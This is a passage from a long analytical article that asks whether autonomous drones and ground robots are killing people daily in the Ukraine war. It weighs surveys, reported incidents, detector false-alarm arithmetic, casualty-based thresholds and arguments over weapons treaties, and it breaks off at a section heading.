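Washington Monthly's reporter also watched a night mission from NC-13's headquarters. Three robots, each about three feet long, set off at midnight to blow up a Russian bunker. A team of five, made up of a commander, three operators and a navigator, guided them for five hours at a fast walking pace. The commander called out the turns while the operators steered with small joysticks. Shortly after five in the morning, a Russian drone hit two of the robots, and their explosion destroyed the third. None had reached the bunker, although the unit says that 75% of its robots reach their targets.

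Navigation is harder for a ground robot than for a flying drone. Once a drone is above the trees and power lines, it has little to run into, and straying a few metres off course hardly matters until the final dive. A ground robot has to find safe ground for every metre of its route. A dark patch ahead may be a shadow, a puddle or a crater deep enough to trap it, and a camera mounted two feet off the ground often shows mostly grass. The route can also change overnight, because shells make new holes and both armies leave behind mines, wrecks and tangled fibre-optic cable from spent drones.

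The robot cannot just stop when it is unsure, as a self-driving taxi might, because anything that Russian drones spot near the front survives only a few minutes. If it stops, it may be destroyed before it can work out where to go. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) compares the task with that of Waymo's driverless taxis, which is a huge problem even with road markings and traffic laws to follow. Computers powerful enough to steer across a battlefield would make the robot more expensive. The army could put the computers somewhere safer and send instructions by radio, but the robot would then depend again on a link that the enemy can jam.

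Ukraine has made progress with self-driving ground vehicles on roads. In October 2026, a Lava vehicle drove itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre supply run near Kharkiv, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, according to the unit's account in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Before the mission, another system had travelled the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain. During the run, the vehicle's software used camera images to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles, and steered accordingly. The operator could change the route or set the speed for each stretch.

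This is a long way for a vehicle to drive itself in a war zone, but having a surveyed road to follow made the drive easier. An assault robot may have to cross a field that nobody on its side has visited for months, and Noone reports that even the latest machine vision struggles in churned-up no man's land.

The mission also involved no choice of target, because the vehicle was carrying supplies. Andrii Kopach, who commands Lava's ground-robot battalion, says the software turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher who steps in when necessary and might eventually supervise several vehicles. That is plainly good for delivering water and ammunition, but if the vehicles were armed, each operator would have less time to study what a gun was pointing at.

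### Gun turrets and the trigger

A robot that cannot drive itself could still be an autonomous weapon. A person could drive it to a crossroads, park it and leave its software to shoot at anyone who came along. Machine target selection on the ground is therefore most likely to begin with parked guns.

Making a robotic turret fire on its own would take little new technology. The turret already has a camera, motors that aim the gun and a link to a gunner. Object-recognition software can mark a person in the picture, and tracking software can keep the barrel on them as they move. The only remaining step is the command to fire. The defence ministry's AI centre wants autonomous turrets, according to Euromaidan Press, "but humans still pull the trigger". Tsvok, the centre's head, would allow an exception when only the enemy can be in front of the gun, so the rule may be less strict than it sounds.

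The best-known Ukrainian gun robot came close to meeting that condition. In 2025 a single Droid TW, a small vehicle with a 12.7-millimetre machine gun, held a contested intersection against Russian attacks for 45 days. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called this the country's "first fully robotic" defence of a position. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that drones overhead detected enemy movement and sent the target data to a remote operator. Washington Monthly adds that the operators sat in a shelter two and a half miles behind the line and controlled the robot by radio.

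"Fully robotic" here means that no soldier stood at the intersection, not that the weapons were fully autonomous. The unit had strong reasons to automate the trigger, since it had a fixed post, a narrow area to cover and operators who were tired over the six weeks, but it still had a person fire the gun. That may have been a matter of principle. NC-13's deputy commander, a 23-year-old with the call sign Bar, told the magazine that "only a man can pull the trigger". Or perhaps nobody trusted the software yet, in which case the practice could change once the software improves.

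Other headlines can be misread in the same way. *Ukraine’s New Robot Fires Grenades Without Seeing the Target* (Litnarovych) describes a turret with an automatic grenade launcher on a ground robot called ARDAL. Grenade launchers can fire over a hill or a wall, as soldiers have done with mortars for more than a century, so "without seeing" presumably means that the target is out of the robot's line of sight.

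People still decide when these robots fire, partly because the connection is good. According to Noone, the robots moved from supply runs to assaults like the one near Dobropillya because Starlink is more reliable than ordinary radio and harder to jam. In February 2026, Starlink blocked Russia's military from using its terminals. As long as the link holds, Ukraine has little need for a robot that decides to fire by itself. Robert Tollast, the RUSI analyst, says Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service. He expects Ukraine to be working hard on autonomy too, and thinks it will "probably crack the problem at scale".

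A crew loses a one-way drone whether or not its link holds, but a ground robot that loses its link could try to drive back the way it came, with its gun. Jamming therefore creates strong pressure to automate a ground robot's driving and weaker pressure to automate its shooting.

### Supply runs and combat missions

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 16,676 in June, according to Gwara Media. The total for the year had passed 66,300 by early July. June averaged more than 550 missions a day, but not all of them were attacks, so the count alone does not prove that ground robots kill people every day.

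Most of the robots' missions are deliveries. The defence ministry says they carry ammunition and food to the front and bring back the wounded and the dead. Robots handle 70% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's frontline logistics, according to an officer cited by the Lowy Institute, and the brigade reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes with them in one month. The institute also cites a unit that sent one Termit robot on 18 supply trips in a month, at almost five hours a trip. In April the ministry planned to order 25,000 more robots within the first half of the year. According to UNITED24 Media, the eventual goal is for robots to do all the supply work at the front.

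The ministry's totals do not separate combat missions from supply missions. If one mission in a hundred involved a weapon, June would have had about 167 armed missions, or five or six a day, enough to make daily deaths conceivable. The real share could be higher or lower, and an armed mission doesn't necessarily kill anyone. Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings* recounts how Russian infantry tried to slip through a foggy tree line on the Novopavlivka front. A gun robot called Liut only pinned them down, and artillery and FPVs then struck them. The company that operates Liut also does mostly logistics.

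Ground robots are also much rarer than aerial drones. Washington Monthly puts Ukraine's production of aerial drones at more than seven million this year and its annual goal for ground robots at 50,000, or about 140 drones for every robot. If autonomous weapons are killing people daily in this war, they are much more likely to be aerial drones than ground robots.

Commanders hope robots will replace up to 30% of personnel in the most dangerous sectors by the end of 2026, according to Kramarenko. A Khartia officer with the call sign "Mathematician" says in *Russian men v Ukrainian robots* that the machines "help us to reduce the number of people we need in combat". People still make the decisions from outside the trenches, though. Somebody drove the robots to the houses near Dobropillya, somebody at NC-13 read the cardboard sign, and a gunner in a shelter spent 45 days covering one intersection.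 Ground robots do kill people in Ukraine, perhaps daily, but in the cases that anyone has described in detail, a person aimed them.

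## Whether any system carries out a whole mission alone

People who doubt that the war has killer robots often argue that no single system, on the ground or in the air, automates a full mission. Three surveys support them, though each makes a slightly different claim, and reports since the summer of 2026 have made some of the surveys' findings out of date.

### The surveys

CSIS published the first in early 2025. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She concluded that AI had improved separate functions, such as navigation and target recognition, but that systems able to work without direct human control were rare and typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

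In an interview about the paper, Bondar told Nover that builders could already combine the functions by fitting a drone with one chip for recognising targets and another for flying. "So basically, this drone can be autonomous," she said. The armed forces did not allow it because the software still made too many mistakes. An army willing to accept more mistakes could allow it without any new invention.

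The Institute for the Study of War surveyed both armies in June 2025, using open sources such as combat footage, news reports and statements by developers and soldiers. It found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. But the same paper describes a Russian drone, with equipment much like the V2U's, that reportedly selected its own targets and struck them without an operator's authorisation. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in test groups of two to six. That is few compared with Ukraine's production of FPV drones, which averaged more than 4,000 a day in 2024.

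Euromaidan Press made the boldest statement. After more than a dozen interviews, it wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet". Its interviewees were more careful. Jack, the National Guard programmer, said such systems are "still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale", which doesn't rule out a few unreliable ones. Walrus expected wider use within 18 months, or by about October 2027. The people quoted mostly work with Ukraine's forces or study Russia from abroad, so the interviews were more likely to reveal a new Ukrainian system than a new Russian one.

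### Reports since April 2026

Two months later, New Scientist published Kokhanovskyi's account of the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar. If he is right, a system had flown a whole mission alone almost two years before Euromaidan Press wrote that no such system existed.

The mission with the ten quadcopters seems to have been a one-off, and nobody knows whether they did better or worse than pilots would have. In an Ars Technica article retold by InternetUA, a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones. Kokhanovskyi wants Ukraine to relax its rule on human verification, according to Small Wars Journal, but the battery of 64 interceptor drones he is now building still requires a person at the last step.

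The Russian strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia followed in July. When the story broke in August, Meduza added that both armies had so far used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. Reports from the autumn mostly agree. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, says AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported at the end of October that Zelensky had warned AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year, so he presumably thinks it does not do so yet.

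The newest assessment, a late-November study by Molfar and AIN, differs sharply from the three surveys. Molfar and AIN argue that Russia needs no better hardware or software to remove the operator. Bondar said something similar in 2025, but about an army that refused to accept the errors, which Molfar and AIN suggest Russia may tolerate. Their study covers Russia's long-range weapons and is better evidence that Russia could remove the operator than of how often it does so.

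### A mission, step by step

The table shows how far software has taken over each step. "Routine" means that crews use it regularly, not that most drones have it.

| Step | Routine | On trial, or reported only occasionally | Still done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Software searches reconnaissance video for equipment | None known | Choosing the destination and the target, or type of target |
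| Navigation | Drones follow programmed routes or compare the ground with stored images | Ground robots drive themselves along surveyed roads | Steering most FPVs and ground robots |
| Detection | Software marks possible targets on the pilot's screen | Drones search with no video link to a pilot | Spotting what the software misses |
| Identification | Software suggests what an object is | Drones act on the label without a check | Telling friend from foe and soldier from civilian |
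| Selection | None confirmed | Drones choose an object in an area or at a site | Nearly all choices |
| Strike | Terminal guidance | Groups of drones time their attacks together | Flying ordinary FPVs into the target |
| Assessment | Software helps sort the video | None known | Judging what the strike did |

Navigation by camera is the oldest of these abilities. Molfar and AIN point out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles compared the ground with stored images in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 missile does the same with a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms and contains an Intel 386, a processor from the same decade. The Susanin module now gives this ability to the cheap Molniya drone.

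Terminal guidance is also maturing. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 tested modules from seven companies against moving ground targets, and six passed and were recommended for purchase, according to the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні. The site's headline exaggerates when it says that the drones "find and destroy targets themselves", because the modules were for terminal guidance.

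Coordination between drones is at an earlier stage. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025. That September, Firstpost, an Indian news site, cited a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones coordinated the timing of their attack among themselves. People may still have chosen the target. Ukraine has also tested GOGOL-M, a "mothership" drone that carries two FPVs up to 300 kilometres. Fedorov said in May 2025 that it could find and strike targets autonomously, but the Institute for the Study of War said its actual autonomy was unclear because it was still being tested.

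A one-way drone cannot assess its own strike because the strike destroys it. Near Chasiv Yar, the crew sent piloted drones to see what the ten quadcopters had hit. CSIS found that people also still did most of the classifying and recording of footage in the defence ministry's video system. A system that carried out a whole mission alone, in the literal sense, would therefore need at least one more drone, with its own software for judging damage.

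### Whether a destination counts as control

If the investigators are right about the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia, the drones navigated, detected an object, selected it and dived without a pilot at any stage. That would meet every condition in Euromaidan Press's definition. People had set the destination and given the software a list of target types, though, and a defender of the "no full mission" statement could argue that this was the most important part of the mission.

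But the definition allows a person to plan the mission, as long as no one pilots the weapon. Somebody decides to launch every weapon and roughly where to send it. If that disqualified a system, no weapon could ever count as carrying out a whole mission alone, and the statement that none does would be true by definition, whatever was happening in Ukraine.

Whoever put a city petrol station into the drone's route had already decided that it was a legitimate target, or did not care whether it was. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' view that attacks like this one leave machines to interpret the laws of war, but a program that matches shapes to a list of propane tanks does not interpret law.

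A more reasonable objection is that the drones performed badly. One hit a wall beside the petrol station, and several failed to explode. But piloted drones also fail constantly, and a failed mission still counts as a mission. So if the Ukrainian account of the Molniyas' software is accurate, the absolute claim that no such system exists is no longer true. Jack's more careful version still holds, because nobody has shown a system that does all this reliably in large numbers.

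### Small images, snow and decoys

One problem is image resolution. At a distance of one kilometre, a drone camera with 1,280 pixels across and a 90-degree field of view captures a strip two kilometres wide. A seven-metre truck seen from the side covers four or five pixels, and a soldier covers less than one. At 300 metres the truck covers about 15 pixels. A 14-megapixel camera like the V2U's would capture the truck at about 15 pixels from a kilometre away, but the drone's computer would have to process more than ten times as much data per frame. A zoom lens also helps, but it narrows the view.

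This may explain why the surveys disagree about range. CSIS reported that software recognised targets from one kilometre away on average in combat, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian developer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. He also said that terminal guidance generally worked on fixed-wing drones but that quadcopters had trouble following moving targets. The September 2026 trial suggests that quadcopters now have less trouble with this, although combat is probably harder than a test.

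Conditions also change faster than training data. Software trained on summer footage may not work well when snow covers the ground. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spiderweb, Russians repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them so that they would no longer match the images stored in a drone. The defence ministry's Avengers team tests its recognition software on pictures of tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, which shows that it expects such tricks.

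Manufacturers are more optimistic. In 2025, a member of The Fourth Law's team told the US news site WhoWhatWhy that the company's system could tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. CSIS also says that AI can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its software identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty and would soon match the best pilots, even in smoke. In his demonstration, the percentages were lower for vehicles farther away. Such a percentage normally measures the software's confidence in a label, not how often the label is right.

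Even a good tracker can lose a target it has already found. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. This error only wasted a drone, but a similar one near a bus could kill civilians.

### Friend, foe and civilian

Software can recognise a truck or a person without identifying which side they are on. Bondar told Nover that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. She described keeping a human in the loop as a safety measure more than an ethical one.

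Civilians and the wounded are harder still, because their protection can depend on what they are doing. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports a test by the US company Vals AI in which leading AI systems marked civilians, medics and ambulances as targets. Vals AI showed 14 systems an AI-generated image and, in one version of the test, told them it came from a computer game. None of the systems was drone software, and one artificial image cannot show how often a weapon would make the same mistake. But a small program on a drone, trained to find vehicles and people, has even less basis for judging whether an attack is lawful. Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC that a human should make the final decision in such cases.

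### The cost of a smarter drone

A Jetson Orin computer costs several hundred dollars, according to The Insider. That adds modestly to the price of a $6,000 Hornet but might double the price of a small FPV. Most developers use the cheaper Raspberry Pi, sometimes with extra memory. Bondar saw no point in putting sophisticated, expensive hardware on a drone whose first flight is usually "a one-way ticket". Thermal cameras, which would help at night, also raise the price. A bigger computer weighs more and uses more power, so the drone can carry less explosive and has a shorter range.

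Better software can still save money. CSIS reports that a crew using autonomous navigation may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If an ordinary FPV costs $500 and the electronics double the price, two drones with the electronics cost $2,000 and eight ordinary ones cost $4,000. But terminal guidance alone provides most of that saving. Letting the drone choose its target mainly saves pilots' time, so paying extra for that makes most sense for an army that is short of pilots or cannot keep a video link open.

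All the parts must also work together. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching terrain, told Euromaidan Press that this software is "one piece of 35 other things" that must work. Walrus expects the full control system to be the hardest part, because it has to interpret the video, remember where the drone has been and send the right commands to the motors. At high speed, a slight delay can ruin an attack. Even if each of a mission's six steps works 90% of the time, the whole mission succeeds only 53% of the time, assuming the failures are independent.

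### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

False alarms are a particular problem for a drone that searches alone, because real targets are usually rare. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95% of targets and 95% of non-targets, and it searches an area containing 100 real targets and 9,900 other objects, such as sheds, wrecks, tractors and bushes.

The detector flags 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, which makes 495 false alarms. About 84% of its 590 alarms are therefore false. A drone that dives at the first thing it flags will probably hit something that is not a target, even though its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

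The share of false alarms depends heavily on where the crew sends the drone. On a road where 90 of every 100 vehicles are military, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms would be false. This helps explain why armies would try independent targeting on supply roads or stretches of front where they believe everyone is an enemy. Any civilians there would still be in danger, because the detector flags one in 20 civilian vehicles.

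Molfar and AIN think Russia could tolerate a 25% error rate. If that means a quarter of strikes hit the wrong thing, a ruthless army might accept it. But if it means the detector is wrong about a quarter of all objects, then in the first example the detector produces 2,475 false alarms and only 75 correct ones. An army would need about 34 drones for each real target, before counting those lost to defences or technical faults. At that rate, even cheap drones would be poor value unless planners sent them only to places full of targets.

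The same arithmetic is why software that makes suggestions to a pilot spread first. In the example with 95% accuracy, the software reduces 10,000 objects to 590, and a person can quickly reject most of the false alarms, any of which could lead to a strike if nobody checked.

### Choosing a target without flying the mission

A system can choose whom it kills without automating a full mission, so these difficulties don't settle whether Knutov is right. If a pilot steers an FPV to a road and then leaves it to pick a truck, the drone selects its own target. A Shahed flying to fixed coordinates automates almost everything except the choice of target. Autonomous weapons could therefore be killing people in Ukraine every day even if every survey were right that no system carries out a whole mission alone.

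## How many deaths, and how often

Drones kill so many people in this war that a weapon responsible for a tiny share of those deaths could still kill somebody every day. The share needed to average one death a day depends on the number of casualties per day, the share of them that drones cause, and the share of casualties who die. Ukraine publishes figures for the first two, but only for Russian losses.

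### Two Ukrainian counts

Ukraine's General Staff estimates Russian losses from unit reports and intelligence. *'One regiment a day'* (Rannou, 2026) reports that its estimate for November 2026 was 68,104, or about 2,270 a day, up from 54,400 in October. The figure combines the killed, wounded and missing, which the daily bulletins don't separate (for example, Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 30, 2026*, 2026). A Western assessment of nearly 70,000 killed or seriously wounded (i24NEWS, *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November*, 2026) gives the Ukrainian estimate some support, although Western officials may rely partly on Ukrainian data.

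The defence ministry keeps a separate count based on video. Crews upload footage of their strikes to DELTA, the army's battlefield data system, and Brave1 checks it. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for drones and other equipment. Interfax-Ukraine's *Army of Drones eliminates over 35,000 occupiers in March* (2026) gives the count for March 2026 as 35,351 killed and seriously wounded, or 1,140 a day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops* gives just over 51,000 for November, so about 17,000 of the losses the General Staff reported that month had no video.

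The ministry's video-based count for March conflicts with the General Staff's figures, although video seems like the more solid evidence. razomua.media's *March could be the bloodiest month for the Russian army in 2026* calculates from General Staff data that Russia lost about 1,038 soldiers a day, or just over 32,000 in a full month. The ministry had therefore verified more casualties than the General Staff thought had occurred. The General Staff may have missed some, or the reviewers may have counted a soldier twice when two drones hit him. Crews stood to gain points from a generous count. The minister, Fedorov, also stood to benefit in a way, since he had told the New York Times that his goal was more than 50,000 casualties a month.

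The share of losses attributed to drones has a similar problem. Fedorov said in July that drones account for about 95% of Russian losses along the front line, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia's losses in March* (2026) gives a figure of 96%, attributing 33,988 casualties to drones and 1,363 to artillery and other attacks. Both figures cover only filmed casualties, which favours drones because attack drones carry cameras, unlike shells and mines. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, instead compares September's drone casualties with the General Staff's total for all causes and gets about 70%.

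The number of drone casualties is a safer starting point for the threshold than a disputed percentage. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the ministry's monthly figures, which total about 302,000 between 1 January and 25 October. That averages 1,013 a day, with monthly averages ranging from 902 in June to 1,132 in April. The average was 985 in May, when Knutov made his claim. The figures have probably risen since. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, only one part of Ukraine's military, say they struck 20,002 Russian soldiers in November, up from 13,468 in September.

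### How many of the casualties die

Most of these figures count the dead and the seriously wounded together, while Knutov spoke only of killing. Estimates of the share of these casualties who die range from about a third to 70%.

The low estimate of the share of Russian casualties who died is about 35%, leaving out the missing. It is based on Zelensky's statement in February 2025 that Russia had lost almost 350,000 soldiers killed and 600,000 to 700,000 wounded, according to Babel's *General Staff*. At the high end, Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps estimated that it killed 6,753 Russians and wounded 3,316 in November 2026, so 67% of those casualties died. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* cites commanders who put the share at up to 70%. A rise is plausible because drones also attack people who try to evacuate the wounded, but a crew watching through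 a drone's camera can't always tell whether a man on the ground is dead.

The independent Russian outlet Mediazona offers a better basis. *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (Farrell, 2026) explains how Mediazona reached that figure for the period up to September 2026. Hackers had leaked Russian death records that pointed to between 394,000 and 450,000 war-related deaths, and Mediazona added soldiers who were missing but not registered as dead. The General Staff's casualty total at the end of September was about 1.54 million, which implies that roughly 46% of the casualties had died. That percentage comes from dividing one organisation's estimate by another's, and it covers the whole war and every kind of weapon. Nobody publishes the share for drone casualties alone, so the calculation below assumes 50% and then tries 35% and 70%.

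### The threshold

Call the number of casualties per day *C*, the share that drones cause *d*, and the share of casualties who die *k*. Drones then kill *C × d × k* people a day. A particular type of drone averages one death a day once it causes a share of drone casualties equal to

1 / (*C × d × k*).

With the video count for March, *C* is 1,140 and *d* is 0.96. If *k* is 0.5, drones killed about 548 Russian soldiers a day, and the threshold is 0.18%, or about one drone casualty in 550.

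An average of one death a day would leave many days without any. If the deaths occur independently, they follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of a day with no deaths is *e* to the power of minus the average. For an average of one, that is 37%. At least one death on 95% of days requires an average of about three a day, or 0.55% of drone casualties. A 95% chance of at least one death every day for 30 days requires an average of about 6.4, or only 1.2% of drone casualties.

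Deaths in real attacks are not independent. Fog can ground the drones for days, and one hit on a truck can kill several people. This clustering leaves more days without a death for the same daily average, so the true thresholds for "every day" are somewhat higher.

| Month | Drone casualties per day | Share who die | Drone deaths per day | Needed for one death a day on average | Needed for a death on 95% of days |
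|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, the lowest | 902 | 35% | 316 | 0.32% | 0.95% |
| May 2026 | 985 | 35% | 345 | 0.29% | 0.87% |
| May 2026 | 985 | 50% | 493 | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| May 2026 | 985 | 70% | 690 | 0.14% | 0.43% |
| November 2026, General Staff total with September's drone share | 1,608 | 70% | 1,125 | 0.09% | 0.27% |

Zelensky said in October that Russia was losing around 200 killed a day near Dobropillya alone (Rushton, 2026, *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*), which makes hundreds of drone deaths a day more plausible, although he, like the ministry, has an interest in high figures. Even if the ministry's figure for drone casualties in May was twice the real number, a type of drone that caused 1.2% of them would kill somebody on 95% of days, assuming that half the casualties die.

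### Drones with terminal guidance

Nobody publishes how many drones have terminal guidance or how many people they kill. The 0.5% share that CSIS reported for 2024 is long out of date, but later deliveries give a better idea. NORDA's 50,000 Underdog modules alone would equip about 0.7% to 0.8% of the six to seven million FPVs that a Pentagon official quoted by NV expected Ukraine to make in 2026.

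That is above the middle estimate for May in both columns of the table, and it leaves out every other manufacturer. The comparison is loose because it sets a share of drones against a share of casualties. Guided drones probably hit more often than piloted ones, which would raise their share of the casualties, but crews often use them against equipment. Kramer reports in *Enter the killer robots* that Fedorov's aides said in May that the technology was focused mostly on identifying military equipment, not soldiers.

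The Hornet allows a rough check that doesn't depend on shares. Ukraine was reportedly using more than 100 a day, mainly against supply trucks. If only half of them hit anything, and one hit in ten killed somebody, they would still kill an average of five people a day, enough for a death on more than 99% of days. Fifty hits a day is plausible, since the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's tally of destroyed Russian vehicles and fuel tanks grew by 8,650, or about 480 a day, between its *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 12, 2026* (2026) and its bulletin for 30 November.

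Drones with terminal guidance very likely kill people every day. This conclusion is based on deliveries, launches and cautious assumptions about how often the drones kill, not on a count of deaths, but the assumptions would have to be badly wrong to change it.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The threshold is just as low for drones that select their own targets, but there are hardly any numbers to compare with it. On the Ukrainian side, the most promising place to look is the supply roads behind Russian lines, where the Azov officer said a person "usually" makes the final decision. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine verified more than 12,000 strikes in November, or about 400 a day, on targets over 20 kilometres behind the front.

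If drones carried out 1% of these strikes without approval, and one strike in ten killed somebody, machine target selection would cause a death every two or three days. Three deaths a day would require about 30 unapproved strikes a day, or 7.5% of the total, which seems a lot for something the officer described as contrary to his corps's policy. In July, Fedorov, who had good reason to promote Ukraine's technology, still described drones attacking independently as the next stage of development. These are reasons to doubt that Ukrainian drones select and kill people without approval every day, but the 1% and one-in-ten rates are only illustrations.

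The only figure for Russia comes from the Institute for the Study of War, which reported in June 2025 that Russia was making 30 to 50 such launches a day. To average one death a day, one in every 30 to 50 launches would have to kill someone. Ukraine makes roughly 16,400 FPVs a day, and its drones killed about 493 Russians a day in May if half the casualties died. That is at most one death for every 33 FPVs, since other drones may have caused some of the deaths. If the Russian drones were equally deadly, they would have killed 0.9 to 1.5 people a day on average, with at least one death on roughly 60% to 80% of days.

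This is close to Knutov's "every day". But the number of launches comes from unconfirmed reports that are a year and a half old, and there is no good reason to think that experimental drones, which often look for equipment, kill as efficiently as skilled pilots hunting infantry. Since then, Russia has also begun putting such software on the cheap Molniya, and nobody outside its forces knows how many of those it launches. The real figure could be well below or well above one death a day.

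The dead in this case would be Ukrainian, and the data on Ukrainian deaths are much poorer. Zelensky said in February 2025 that 46,000 of the country's soldiers had died and almost 380,000 had been wounded, but he did not say what share of these casualties drones had caused. That is about 42 deaths a day since the start of the full-scale invasion. Only 11% of these casualties died, far below any estimate for the Russians, probably because the Ukrainian total includes lighter wounds. Rushton writes that drones now cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides. If Russian drones cause 70% of 42 deaths a day, one death a day is 3.4% of the drone deaths and three are 10%. Both percentages would be lower if Ukraine has understated its dead or if its losses have grown since.

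Civilian death counts don't show how many people autonomous weapons have killed. Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera article, reports at least 33 civilians killed in the first days of December, but both drones and missiles were involved. Zelensky said Russia had launched about 1,960 drones at Ukrainian cities the week before. It is unknown how many of them carried software that could select a target, or how many people those drones killed.

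### Deaths that leave no video

The lack of documented cases would be strong evidence against Knutov if somebody were looking for them systematically, but the existing counts are badly suited to finding them. Ukraine's video count includes a strike only if there is footage, and a drone without a link transmits none. Unless the crew sends another drone to look afterwards, as the crew near Chasiv Yar did, the crew earns no points and the deaths go unverified.

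The 17,000 Russian casualties without video in November could include many such cases. If half of these soldiers died, about 280 deaths a day went unfilmed, and 1% of those would be nearly three a day. Artillery, mines and ordinary drones whose crews lost the video feed presumably caused most or all of the unfilmed deaths. The official count therefore can't be expected to include deaths identified as caused by autonomous weapons, but the missing video isn't evidence that there were any.

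Even where footage exists, it would not settle whether autonomous weapons kill daily, because the published totals do not record whether a person or a machine chose the target. Ukrainian soldiers logged 1.8 million mission results in September, or 60,000 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). If drones that choose their own targets flew 30 missions a day, they would account for one in 2,000, so an experimental weapon would also be hard to notice.

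Often there is no body to examine either, because crews cannot recover the dead under constant drone attack. Farrell reports that Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 Russian soldiers as missing since 2023 and that fewer than 10% later turned up alive.

Drones that choose their own targets are unlikely to be killing civilians in Ukrainian cities every day. At three deaths a day since the Zaporizhzhia strike in July, they would have killed about 450 people by early December. If many of those people had been civilians in places where investigators collect wreckage, those investigators should have found more than one well-documented case by now. The scarcity of documented cases proves very little about deaths among soldiers at the front.

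A random sample of drone deaths could narrow the range, if investigators could establish who or what chose each target. They would need about 490 cases, all with targets chosen by a person, to be 95% confident that machine-selected deaths were below the 0.61% threshold for May. For the 0.20% threshold, they would need nearly 1,500. So far investigators have published the contents of only a handful of drones.

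## Whether it is too late for strict controls

Knutov's view that strict controls come too late is a judgement about policy, so counting deaths cannot settle it. His reasons are unknown, but other people have said much the same. In October 2026, LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the drone-software company The Fourth Law, under the headline "Stopping development is already impossible". His company has a commercial interest in that being true. The argument goes roughly like this:

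1. Armies in Ukraine already use weapons that choose their own targets.
2. No army gives up a useful weapon in the middle of a war.
3. A piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so nobody can check who is breaking the rules.
4. The parts are cheap, and traders resell them all over the world.
5. Strict controls therefore come too late.

### Too late for what

It is almost certainly too late to prevent the first use of an autonomous weapon. The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar and the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia are probable cases, and armies had radar-hunting drones long before either. Supporters of a treaty accept this. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, says Brazil's delegate told the November conference in Geneva that such weapons "are already in use" and that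 governments "are late" in making rules for them. The delegate meant this as a reason to hurry. Use still seems limited. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that activists know of select instances of drones striking independently, but that there has been no widespread rollout.

It is probably too late for a total ban as well, and may have been since Israel fielded the Harpy. A ban on everything that meets the CCW description would cover radar-seeking munitions, some artillery shells and any interceptor drone that destroys a Shahed without human approval. Armies that own these weapons will not scrap them. The ICRC instead wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, a drone that finds and destroys a tank by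 itself could remain lawful.

The serious disagreement is therefore about limits, such as a ban on machines that select people as targets or a duty to keep a person in control. The fact that the weapons have already been used doesn't rule out such limits, since most weapons restrictions in the laws of war apply to weapons that armies were already using.

### Weapons that armies have given up

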